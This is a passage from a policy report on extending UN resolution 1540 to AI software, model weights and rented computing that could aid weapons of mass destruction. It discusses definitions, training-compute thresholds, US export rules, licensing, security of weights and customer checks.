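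The case is better for unpublished models or design tools that tests have shown to give serious help with a weapon. States can still prevent the theft or release of such a model, and only a few companies may have one. A universal rule would also keep developers from avoiding controls by moving to a country without them, which voluntary lists don't prevent. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst saw the removal of safe havens as one of the main benefits of resolution 1540. States with no such developers would have little to do beyond passing a basic law, although even that can be difficult for a government with few specialists.

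One argument for a Council vote is that it is faster than negotiating a treaty. The General Assembly took seven years to negotiate its convention on nuclear terrorism, which it adopted in April 2005. AI models improve so quickly that a treaty would probably arrive too late to affect the models that prompted it. For the same reason, however, a technical description written into a resolution could be out of date within a year.

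A time limit would help with this problem. In 2004 Egypt wanted any Council measure to last only until states could conclude a treaty, and Malaysia, Nigeria, Namibia and Kuwait took similar positions. China also favoured a global treaty in the longer term. But the Council gave the duties in resolution 1540 no end date, and states have never negotiated a general treaty to replace them. The Council has set a time limit in other general legislation, such as its request to the International Criminal Court, which lasted twelve months at a time. New paragraphs on AI could expire with the Committee's mandate in November 2032 unless the Council renewed them. Members would then have to examine whether the controls had worked, and governments that opposed the controls would not be accepting them permanently.

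## Defining the controlled software, models and computing

If the Council extends resolution 1540, licensing officers in every member state will have to decide whether it covers a particular program, set of model weights or contract for rented computing. Drafters can identify controlled items by a technical description, by the user's purpose or the supplier's knowledge, by what a model can do in tests, or by how much computing was used to train it. None of these methods is adequate alone. The most workable combination uses existing lists for specialised software, tested capability for unpublished models, and the supplier's knowledge for everything else.

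The clause also has to name the right objects, which it can do by referring to software, model weights and computing rather than "artificial intelligence". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats AI chips, model weights and the safeguards on AI services as separate points of control, each with its own measures. A single definition of "artificial intelligence" would not distinguish between them. The term also may not last. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a US export-control rule, follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" instead.

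Model weights need their own mention because they are not clearly software. When the United States briefly controlled them, it classified them as technology rather than software.

### A technical list entry

A list entry describes an item by its features or function, so an exporter can check a product against it without investigating the customer. This works well for specialised programs, such as the missile simulators that existing lists cover, but badly for general-purpose AI models, because the features an entry would describe also serve millions of harmless uses.

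Drafters should define controlled software by what it does rather than how it works. In January 2020 the US government began to control certain software for analysing geospatial images, such as satellite photographs. One criterion was the use of a deep convolutional neural network, a common technique for recognising objects in pictures. According to Hyuk Kim's article on resolution 1540, *Artificial Intelligence*, companies such as ride-hailing services objected that this criterion merely described a widely used technique. An entry for "neural networks trained on protein sequences" would have the same fault, since it would cover much ordinary drug research.

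An entry covers fewer products when it requires several features at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reprints a US entry that applies only to products that both extract raw data from a device and get around its login controls. The entry's notes exclude debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, and tools limited to removing a manufacturer's restrictions.

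The Wassenaar Arrangement's entry on intrusion software needed exceptions of this kind. The 2013 text controlled products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself, which an infected laptop could carry across a border without its owner's knowledge. The control on technology alarmed security researchers, because someone who explains a newly found flaw to a foreign software company may be passing on such technology.

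In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also replaced the broad words "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". The amended entry is still on the Wassenaar list and in EU and US law. An entry for biological design tools would need a similar exception from the start, so that during an outbreak laboratories could share a program that predicts which mutations might evade a vaccine.

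### The user's purpose and the supplier's knowledge

A purpose test can cover any item, including a general language model or an hour of rented computing. Under the EU's catch-all control, for example, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. An exporter that is itself aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

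The definition of knowledge matters because a narrow one would let a supplier protect itself by not asking questions. US export rules include awareness that something is highly probable, and they allow officials to infer knowledge when a supplier deliberately avoids the facts. In May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the US government warned in a policy statement that supplying chips for training AI models could require a licence if the supplier knew that the resulting model was meant for weapons of mass destruction.

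A user's purpose can change after the sale. Kim describes a study in which researchers retrained a surveillance model, originally trained on daytime images, with infrared images to detect people at night, without needing the original dataset. Somebody could similarly retrain a civilian model for weapons work, so the purpose a buyer states in a licence application is less informative for a model than for a machine tool.

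The US rule of November 2026 covers data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule still applies if a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and took on these customers later.

Kim expects officials to rely more on who the user is, because a model's technical features, destination and stated purpose are weak guides. He also sees a political drawback, because governments can agree about well-known terrorist organisations but disagree about many other users. A country whose university cannot get a licence may conclude that the exporting government regards it as a rival. Controls that the Council intended for non-state actors could then become part of the competition between states. A UN clause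 should therefore refer to a weapons purpose and leave out lists of suspect countries.

Like other catch-all controls, a purpose test cannot deal with anonymous downloads, and it does little about a front company with a plausible story.

### Measured capability

A capability test measures how much a model helps people make or use a weapon. It is the most direct of the four tests, because it can identify a small biological tool as well as a large chatbot without covering harmless models. But the result depends on who does the testing, which tools they connect to the model and how hard they try to overcome its refusals. A model that passes in March might fail in June because somebody has connected it to better laboratory software.

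Governments have no common test for dangerous AI models that they could put in a resolution. Özcan and colleagues found no shared standard for deciding when a developer can safely publish a model's weights, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose basing a model's openness on a rigorous risk assessment and restricting access more where the risks are credible. The Council could adopt that principle, but each state would still need to choose its own tests.

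Drafters must also decide what to compare a model with. A group with only internet access, like the one in Gupta and colleagues' study, is a better baseline than other published models because those models improve with every release. A resolution could set the threshold at "substantial" help and leave the exact improvement required to technical guidance.

A capability test also has no effect on a model that nobody has tested, so developers would have a reason not to test their models unless another rule specified which ones they had to test. That rule could be based on the amount of computing used to train a model.

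### Computing used in training

Developers can estimate the computing needed to train a typical language model before they start, using a simple formula:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of a DNA sequence. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. In models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

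Training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training a biological model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens, close to the figures for the Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2, takes about 2.2 × 10^24. The table also includes a smaller, hypothetical biological model.

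| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| Large biological model | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2.2% |
| Small biological model | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.18% | 0.018% |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US control on weights began at 10^26. All three models in the table fall below both figures. To reach 10^26, the developer of the language model would have to train it on about 238 trillion tokens, nearly sixteen times as many as it used. A clause based only on these thresholds would control the largest chatbots but miss a specialised biological model.

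A lower threshold for biology would partly correct this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The large biological model in the table used about 22 times the lower threshold. The small one still falls below it, as would many useful design tools.

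The number of parameters is an even rougher measure. The EU AI Act's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. All three models in the table have at least a billion parameters, although two handle only biological sequences.

Computing thresholds can also miss a small model trained on a larger model's answers, because the formula counts only the small model's own training. They depend on honest records too, because an official who obtains a file of weights can count the parameters but cannot tell how many tokens the developer used in training.

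A threshold for rented computing can measure the rate of processing instead of the total. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 US rule applies above an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12,000,000. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of full speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and could train the large biological model in about 83 days.

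A customer could therefore stay just under the US threshold and finish such a model in less than three months. This makes the threshold a poor one for the United Nations to copy, but not wrong for the US purpose, which is to keep companies in rival countries from training the most advanced models.

### The US control on model weights

The United States made the most detailed attempt so far to control model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) reports that officials would refuse applications by default. An exception let companies from the United States and eighteen listed allies and partners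 receive the weights if they stored them securely in permitted locations.

The bureau argued that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It partly justified its computing threshold by the risk from specialised models, giving the example of one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might help non-experts produce a weapon cheaply. But the threshold was suited to the most advanced general models and would not have covered most such specialised models, including the large biological one in the table.

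Open-weight models did not need a licence, and their publication could also exempt closed models. The National Law Review explains that the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that level would have been exempt. This kept the government from restricting abilities that people could already download, but only if models trained with equal computing had equal abilities. For example, the publication of an ordinary chatbot could have exempted a closed biological model trained with fewer operations, even if the chatbot lacked that model's abilities.

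The entry covered a retrained open model only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. Retraining a model on weapons data would normally take far fewer operations.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The text remained in the federal regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on remote access formally rescinded most of it, including 4E091.

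The bureau never enforced the rule, so its history provides no evidence on whether controlling weights prevents theft or slows research. Drafters can still use parts of its wording, but they cannot cite 4E091 as a working national control.

### Electronic transfers and remote use

The clause must define both the item and what counts as supplying it. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation treats sending software or technology abroad by any electronic means as an export, as well as making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A developer who puts a listed program on a server for foreign customers to download may therefore need a licence before anybody has downloaded it. The regulation remains in force, and the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2026) notes that the European Commission published a report on its implementation on 25 June 2026.

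The phrase "making available" is useful for a UN clause because it covers downloads more clearly than "shipment or transmission", but it does not settle whether remote use is an export. The 2025 US rule settled this for model weights by imposing no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. That approach was simple and kept AI services open to the world, but it would have left providers free to offer a dangerous model without safeguards.

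The rule did, however, protect the weights behind such services. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, includes security conditions for approved data centres. Operators had to limit how quickly information could leave through any connection to the weights. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A UN clause could likewise distinguish between using a model and obtaining a copy.

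### Published information and basic research

EU and US law contain public-domain exemptions like those in the supplier arrangements' lists. Under the 2025 US rule, a company would have needed a licence to send controlled model weights to one foreign laboratory, but such an exemption would have let it post them on the internet for everyone without one. The rule expressly protected "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

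To avoid this result, a clause could exempt items that are already public but treat the *first* publication of a dangerous item as a transfer. Scientists would have good reason to worry, because this could require them to seek permission before publishing. To reduce the burden, the clause could exempt papers and apply only to software and weights that have failed a capability test.

US encryption rules offer an argument for that distinction, because they control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any "informational value". A research paper explains how a design tool works, while the file of weights does the design work for whoever runs it. The distinction is imperfect, since a good enough paper may allow another laboratory to rebuild the tool, but rebuilding takes skill and money that downloading does not.

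The exemption for basic research is harder to apply. The EU defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing experiments that made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. A district court ruled in 2013 that the exemption did not apply, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. Many biological design tools also have both scientific and practical aims.

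Exemptions also depend on whether a state classifies model weights as technology or software. The EU's research exemption covers only technology, while its publication exemption covers both. A university might claim the research exemption for an unpublished model if the state classified weights as technology, as the United States did, but not if the state classified them as software. A UN clause should therefore state how the research exemption applies to weights.

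### A model clause

The following clause is the author's illustration, and no government has proposed it. "Such a weapon" means throughout a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its means of delivery.

> 1. "Controlled digital item" means software or model weights that could help somebody make or use such a weapon, and that
>
> (a) are covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or by the state's own control list, as updated from time to time; or
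>
> (b) remain unpublished and, in a test that the state recognises, have given users substantial help towards such a weapon, compared with what they could do without AI models.
>
> 2. "Transfer" means sending a copy, making one available (including by first publication), or letting another person run the item remotely.
>
> 3. Any other software, model weights or computing service falls within this resolution if the supplier knows, or has been told by the authorities, that the recipient wants it for such a weapon.
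>
> 4. Paragraph 1 does not cover the findings and methods of basic scientific research, but this exception does not extend to working software or model weights.

Paragraph 1(a) mostly restates the existing coverage of listed software and keeps the exemptions in each list. The main addition is paragraph 1(b), which covers unpublished models based on their capability. Paragraph 3 is a catch-all control. The table applies the clause to the six items considered earlier.

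| Item | Result | Over-reach or under-reach |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-design software on a control list | Covered by 1(a) | Over-reach: partners in a civilian rocket project may need a licence to run it remotely |
| Listed software for controlling production equipment | Covered by 1(a) | Over-reach: remote maintenance of a foreign vaccine plant may count as a transfer |
| A published biological design tool | Usually covered only by 3 | Under-reach: anybody can still download it anonymously |
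| The weights of a general language model | Covered by 1(b) if unpublished and shown to give substantial help | Under-reach: published weights and untested models escape |
| Rented computing | Covered only by 3 | Under-reach: a front company can hide its purpose |
| A chatbot's answer | Covered through the model if 1(b) applies; otherwise only by 3 | Over-reach: every foreign user's conversation becomes a transfer |

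The last row shows a serious drafting error. If a company's unpublished model failed the test, paragraph 2 would require the company to get permission before serving any foreign customer, even one who only wanted help with cooking or tax forms. Drafters could correct this by adding "without effective safeguards against such help" to the end of paragraph 2. The company could then continue its ordinary service if it blocked dangerous requests, but it would still need permission to send anyone the weights. The added words would not help the vaccine plant, but governments could issue general licences covering its routine maintenance.

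The under-reach is harder to correct. States cannot control copies that people have already downloaded, but they could more easily deal with untested models by requiring tests above 10^25 training operations for general models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The large biological model in the earlier table would need a test, while the 70-billion-parameter language model would not. Smaller tools would still need list entries.

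"A test that the state recognises" also leaves a loophole, because a government could recognise a very easy test or none at all. The Council could require independent testers and an internet-only comparison group. More detailed conditions would make the duty more uniform across states, but they would be harder to agree on and go out of date sooner.

### Keeping the definition current

The phrase "as updated from time to time" would make clear that the resolution refers to current lists, but it would strengthen the objection from states that do not help write them. The Council could weaken that objection by letting a state decline a new entry if it explains to the 1540 Committee how it controls the same risk. A state could still give a poor explanation, but other governments would see it.

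The EU keeps its permanent legal duties separate from its list of controlled items, which changes. Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* describes how the European Commission amended the list in September 2025 through a delegated regulation. EU governments and the European Parliament can object to such a measure, but they do not have to renegotiate the Dual-Use Regulation each time the list changes. The Security Council could similarly attach a technical annex and authorise the 1540 Committee to update it. But because the Committee works by consensus, one member could block updates.

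The arrangements, particularly the Australia Group for biological tools, may be better placed to do the technical work. The Australia Group (2026) reports that its 42 member countries and the EU met in Paris in June, and that members use the group to discuss emerging technology and harmonise their controls. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says a plenary considered the proliferation risks of AI and updates to the common lists. The ministry also says that two non-members, Albania and Montenegro, had declared that they would follow the group's rules.

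Relying on the group would not satisfy everybody. SIPRI (2025) cites its stagnant membership, doubts about its resources and procedures, calls for more transparency, and disputes over its legitimacy. Publishing draft entries for comment by non-members would answer some of that criticism and might also reveal problems like those in the first intrusion-software text. The Wassenaar Arrangement reported in 2025 that its experts kept in informal contact with the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group on list issues, and that it had briefed non-participating states on changes to its lists. These contacts could also help the arrangements agree on one definition of model weights.

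Numerical thresholds will need the most frequent changes. The US rule of 2025 adjusted its computing limit automatically, but only upwards and only in response to published models. Better training methods may require a lower limit, because they let developers get the same ability from less computing. Figures such as 10^23 should therefore go in the Committee's voluntary guides or in national regulations, where officials can revise them after new tests. Changing a figure in the resolution itself would require another Council vote.

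## The duties states would have to write into national law

Each government would have to turn new duties on AI into statutes, licences and police powers, as it must with the existing duties, because a Security Council resolution does not bind software companies directly. Marelli, in *Note from the Editor*, the introduction to an issue of the journal 1540 Compass, stresses that the existing border and export duties apply to every state, whether or not it belongs to an export control regime. Most of the resolution's duties have a workable digital counterpart, but those that treat an item as a single object in a known place carry over badly, because a file can be in many places at once.

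| Existing duty | Digital counterpart | What a statute would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1: give no support to weapons efforts | Public laboratories and state-owned data centres refuse them models and computing | A duty on public bodies to check their users |
| 2: forbid private weapons efforts and help for them | A ban on knowingly supplying AI help | A separate offence, with attempts and financing |
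| 3(a): account for items and secure them | A register of every copy of sensitive weights and everyone with access | Access logs and a duty to report theft |
| 3(b): protect items physically | Guarded server rooms and restricted network connections | Minimum security standards and inspections |
| 3(c): police borders and brokers | Tracing of electronic transfers and checks on resellers | Power to preserve and obtain records |
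| 3(d): control exports and end users | Licences for uploads, downloads and remote access | Definitions of each transfer, customer checks and penalties |

### A crime of helping a weapons effort

States must already forbid any form of assistance to a weapons effort, so a government can create a specific offence for AI help without waiting for the Council. General criminal law may not be enough, because in many legal systems an accomplice is guilty only if somebody else commits or attempts the main crime. Police may want to stop a group planning a nerve agent long before that point.

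A statute should make it a crime in itself to supply software, model weights, computing or instruction to anyone the supplier knows is seeking a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the help worked. The offence should also apply to the state's nationals and companies when they act abroad.

The mental state that the law requires should depend on the penalty. The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill on export controls, defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". That range may suit a licensing system that punishes carelessness with fines. A crime with a long prison sentence should require that the accused knew the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Otherwise an engineer could go to prison for failing to recognize a customer's intentions.

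A company rarely knows what its chatbot has told a particular user unless its staff review the account. If they conclude that the user is trying to make a weapon, the offence should cover any help the company gives that user afterwards. This would give companies a reason to review fewer accounts. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that report promptly and by requiring some monitoring of models that have failed a capability test. They should also exempt authorised testers, who ask models for dangerous help to find weaknesses.

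### Security for sensitive weights

A developer with controlled weights would have to keep a register of copies, encrypt them and limit the number of people who can open them. The register would be less informative than an inventory of uranium, because a thief can copy weights without leaving anything missing at the next count. The law would therefore have to concentrate on controlling what data can leave the developer's facilities.

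A regulator cannot keep a model's weights from leaking simply by capping the total traffic from a popular service. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, occupy about a terabyte. A connection that carries 63 kilobytes a second could leak them in six months, the period that the unenforced US rule of 2025 used in its security conditions. If a chatbot sends each user 200 bytes of text a second, about 300 simultaneous users produce that much traffic. The regulator has to require an interface that passes only text answers, and send inspectors who can judge whether the company has built one.

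### Why nobody can recall a published model

Security rules come too late for weights that a developer has already published. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off, and releasing a safer version does not replace the copies people already have. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Reflection's Beam takes about 33 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

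A government could order the large hosting sites to remove the file, which would stop some casual users. But people would probably have posted copies elsewhere or shared them directly between computers. Filters that look for a file's digital fingerprint would miss altered versions, because retraining a model, or even rounding its numbers, changes the fingerprint. Prosecuting everyone who kept a copy would be disproportionate, since nearly all of them would have downloaded it for harmless reasons.

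A statute can do more before a developer publishes a model than afterwards. For example, it can require the developer to offer the model only as an online service for a period before publication, so that some misuse comes to light while the developer can still withdraw the model.

### Licences for uploads, downloads and remote access

Paragraph 3(d) requires export controls, which states usually apply through licences. The EU's dual-use regime covers exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). That breadth is useful for AI. An engineer who sets up a controlled design tool for a foreign customer over a video call provides technical assistance, even if someone else supplied the software. A firm that resells access to another company's model acts much like a broker.

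A licensing authority could license each transfer of controlled weights separately but give an online service one general licence, since it could not license every request to a service with millions of users. The general licence would require the provider to maintain its safeguards, check customers and keep records. Uploading weights to a foreign data centre should need its own permission if the centre's staff or owners could copy the file.

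Even a careful exporter would find some of these duties hard to meet. The *Twelfth Meeting of the Chaudfontaine Group* (2023) explains that compliance means recognising controlled items, assessing countries and final users, and stopping a transfer when necessary. It describes stopping a transfer as "very difficult" when people pass on technology by telephone or e-mail, at a conference or within an international research project.

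### Kim's argument about end users

Hyuk Kim, a fellow at the Stimson Center's 38 North programme, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes the end user the most important factor in a licensing decision. Officials normally weigh an item's potential use in weapons, its destination, its stated use and its end user, and no single factor usually settles the decision. Kim thinks AI makes the first three less informative.

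The item reveals little because AI is a set of techniques that many industries use, and it is usually controlled only when combined with something on a control list. Kim gives the example of an engineer who can detect anomalies in data, which is an ordinary civilian skill. If the engineer uses that skill to write software that finds faults in equipment for producing controlled materials, the work may become a transfer of controlled technology. The stated use is unreliable because a customer can retrain a model for another purpose.

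The destination matters less because people can send software by e-mail or through a cloud service. Many cloud services offer development tools and specialised chips, so a weapons programme can build a model without importing hardware. Kim concludes that officials must look beyond goods crossing borders to dealings between people of different nationalities, such as scientific collaborations.

Kim also warns that this approach could gradually shift the focus of resolution 1540 from non-state actors to states. If the foreign ministry has more influence over licences than the officials responsible for non-proliferation, its view of a rival country may decide the case. Some states already feared in 2004 that others could take coercive measures against them under the resolution. Kim wants governments to agree on how to distinguish state from non-state actors.

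Paragraph 3(d) already requires end-user controls, so governments would not be asking about the customer for the first time. Kim is concerned about how they would use the answer, and the US rule of November 2026 supports that concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that justify the rule, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters. The requirement could apply to a Chinese drug company that rents enough computing power, but would not apply to a terrorist group's front company in Europe.

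A law implementing resolution 1540 should instead be based on customers' conduct, such as using a false identity or showing an interest in nerve agents that their business does not explain. Officials would still have trouble with state-owned companies and universities, where Kim's distinction is hardest to draw.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal to "know your customer" rules in other industries and noted that it would also cover the providers' foreign resellers. Providers would also have had to report certain customers who were training large AI models.

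The legal basis for the identity checks was executive order 13984. The basis for the reporting duty was President Biden's 2023 order, which has since been revoked. AGORA's tracker entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry is based on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade association i2Coalition asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. The request is understandable because a provider often cannot tell what a customer is training without inspecting private data. A weapons group would sign a false certificate, but prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a customer lied on a form than that it was planning an attack.

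*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 26 June 2026. The act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. A similar law implementing resolution 1540 could cover any customer, foreign or domestic, suspected of seeking a weapon.

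AI developers can also check customers even when no law requires it. Anthropic was preparing to ask some Claude users to verify their identity, possibly with government documents, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). These checks give investigators an initial name to look into, but they do not stop someone with a clean record or a stolen passport. They also require many harmless users to hand over sensitive documents.

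### US rules on remote access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat providing cloud computing as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The act would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress.

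The bill would cover rented computers only where officials determine that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. States implementing a UN text would likewise need a risk test, to avoid licensing all computing, and a definition that providers cannot escape by renaming their service.

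The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 regulates chips rather than the cloud service itself. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

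The rule's details may still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. The firm also notes that the rule covers US chips built into foreign products, however small their share of the product. Few other governments could copy this approach, because it relies on American control of technology that data centres elsewhere need.

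### A provider, a server and a customer in three states

Suppose a company in state A has an unpublished biological model that, in tests, gave users substantial help towards making a weapon. The company runs the model on rented servers in state B. A customer in state C, posing as a vaccine start-up, opens an account and tries to get around the model's safeguards.

State A can require a licence when the company uploads the weights to B, and another when it offers the service to customers in C. But if A's law covers only files that leave its territory, it does not cover the remote use, because that traffic runs between B and C. State B could license the service because the model is on its territory, but it may not know the model is there, since the data centre's operator may see only a rented machine and encrypted files. State C would normally have nothing to license, because its resident is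 receiving a service and exporting nothing.

State A should take the lead because it has authority over the people who can repair the model or close the account. State B could accept State A's licence and concentrate on the security of the data centre.

All three states would have to help with an investigation. A can order the company to hand over account records, B can stop anyone deleting data from the servers, and C's police can search the customer's premises and make an arrest. Resolution 1540 only calls on states to cooperate against trafficking, so they would need another legal basis for exchanging evidence. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, provides for parties to share electronic evidence of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A legislature that wants to use the convention should set the maximum sentence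 for AI assistance at four years or more.

| State with no relevant law | What the others can do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A (provider) | B can restrict the service if its law covers remote use; C can arrest the customer | Any reliable way to make the company test its model, check customers or produce records |
| B (servers) | A can regulate its company; C can arrest the customer | Security inspections and quick preservation of data |
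| C (customer) | A can order the company to close the account and can prosecute staff who knowingly helped | Arrest and search in C, and probably extradition, which usually requires a crime in both countries |

State C would already breach paragraph 2 if it had no law against private weapons efforts. A state that only failed to license the model might be complying with the present text, as long as no list covered the model. A universal rule would therefore make the most difference in State A.

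The US chip rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so it could in principle bring in a fourth state. It would probably not help here, because one customer's questions fall far below its computing threshold.

### The record on existing duties

New duties would fall on governments that have not finished carrying out their existing ones. By March 2026, eight UN members had never submitted a report. The 56 per cent implementation rate from the 2022 comprehensive review combines measures from guarding pathogens to policing borders, so it does not show how many states have export laws, control lists or controls on intangible transfers. Drafters should check the matrix fields for each of these before deciding how far a digital duty can rely on existing laws and controls.

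Other figures also suggest that many governments give the resolution little attention. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* counts 47 states, about a quarter of the UN's membership, that have submitted voluntary plans for carrying it out. It also describes a survey of the officials who serve as states' contacts for the Committee, which reached 105 of the 123 states that had such a contact in 2020. Only 34 replied, and many had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

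Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation count AI among the new challenges and call for robust, universal implementation of the resolution, according to the center's *UNSCR 1540* (2024). Putting implementation first is right for a country without an export law, but less persuasive for one with advanced AI developers and unpublished weights to protect.

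### Costs and assistance

Poorer states would need lawyers, licensing officers and investigators who understand software. The Stimson Center reports that governments with less capacity already struggle to choose among overlapping demands from treaties, UN resolutions and export control regimes. The Committee's experts are not allowed to tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution. Governments therefore tend to start with what they care about or can most easily get help with, which may not be their greatest risk.

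Developing countries could also lose access to technology. The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) collects states' views on subjects including undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. AI controls could add to these complaints, because a university without its own computing centre depends heavily on foreign models and rented machines. If a cautious provider refused to serve a whole country to avoid the cost of checking customers, honest researchers there would suffer most.

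A government can keep the burden in proportion to its country's AI industry and computing capacity. A state with no AI developer and no large data centre needs the criminal offence, a catch-all control and police who can answer a foreign request for evidence. It has little need for detailed security standards for model weights until a company there holds some.

Many compliance costs are about the same for small firms as for large ones. A five-person biology start-up whose model failed a capability test would need much the same protection against theft as a multinational. The law could let the start-up store the model's weights with an approved host. A university could receive one licence for a research project and its named partners, so scientists would not need permission for every file they exchange.

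Existing assistance could cover much of the legal work. A UN trust fund pays for workshops and training, and in a Stimson Center pilot project, volunteer lawyers and students drafted prototype laws, mainly for the Caribbean. VERTIC, a London organisation, has produced toolkits for legislators. The 1540 Committee also matches states that need help with those that offer it. According to Marelli, Botswana received support for its national action plan this way.

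Training on electronic transfers also exists. About 400 officials from 31 countries attended Japan's February 2022 export control seminar, which included a panel on intangible transfers, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2023). In Germany, regulators and academics have worked with the UN's disarmament office on user-friendly guidance about such transfers.

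Seminars do not fund licensing officers' salaries over the following ten years, and few countries could afford their own laboratory for testing dangerous models. The others could save money by accepting a foreign institute's results, but governments that resent following other countries' control lists might also object to relying on foreign tests.

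## Winning agreement in the Security Council

A narrow extension of resolution 1540 to AI could probably find nine votes in 2027, but Russia, China or the United States might veto it. Russia wants to keep new technology out of the 1540 Committee's work. China opposes controls that restrict other countries' peaceful use of AI, and the United States opposes UN governance of AI. The draft most likely to avoid all three vetoes would deal only with private groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and would give no UN body authority over AI developers. Its sponsors should decide early what they will not give up, because in 2022 objections from Russia alone led the drafters of the last resolution on the subject to weaken their text repeatedly within three days.

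### The 2022 renewal

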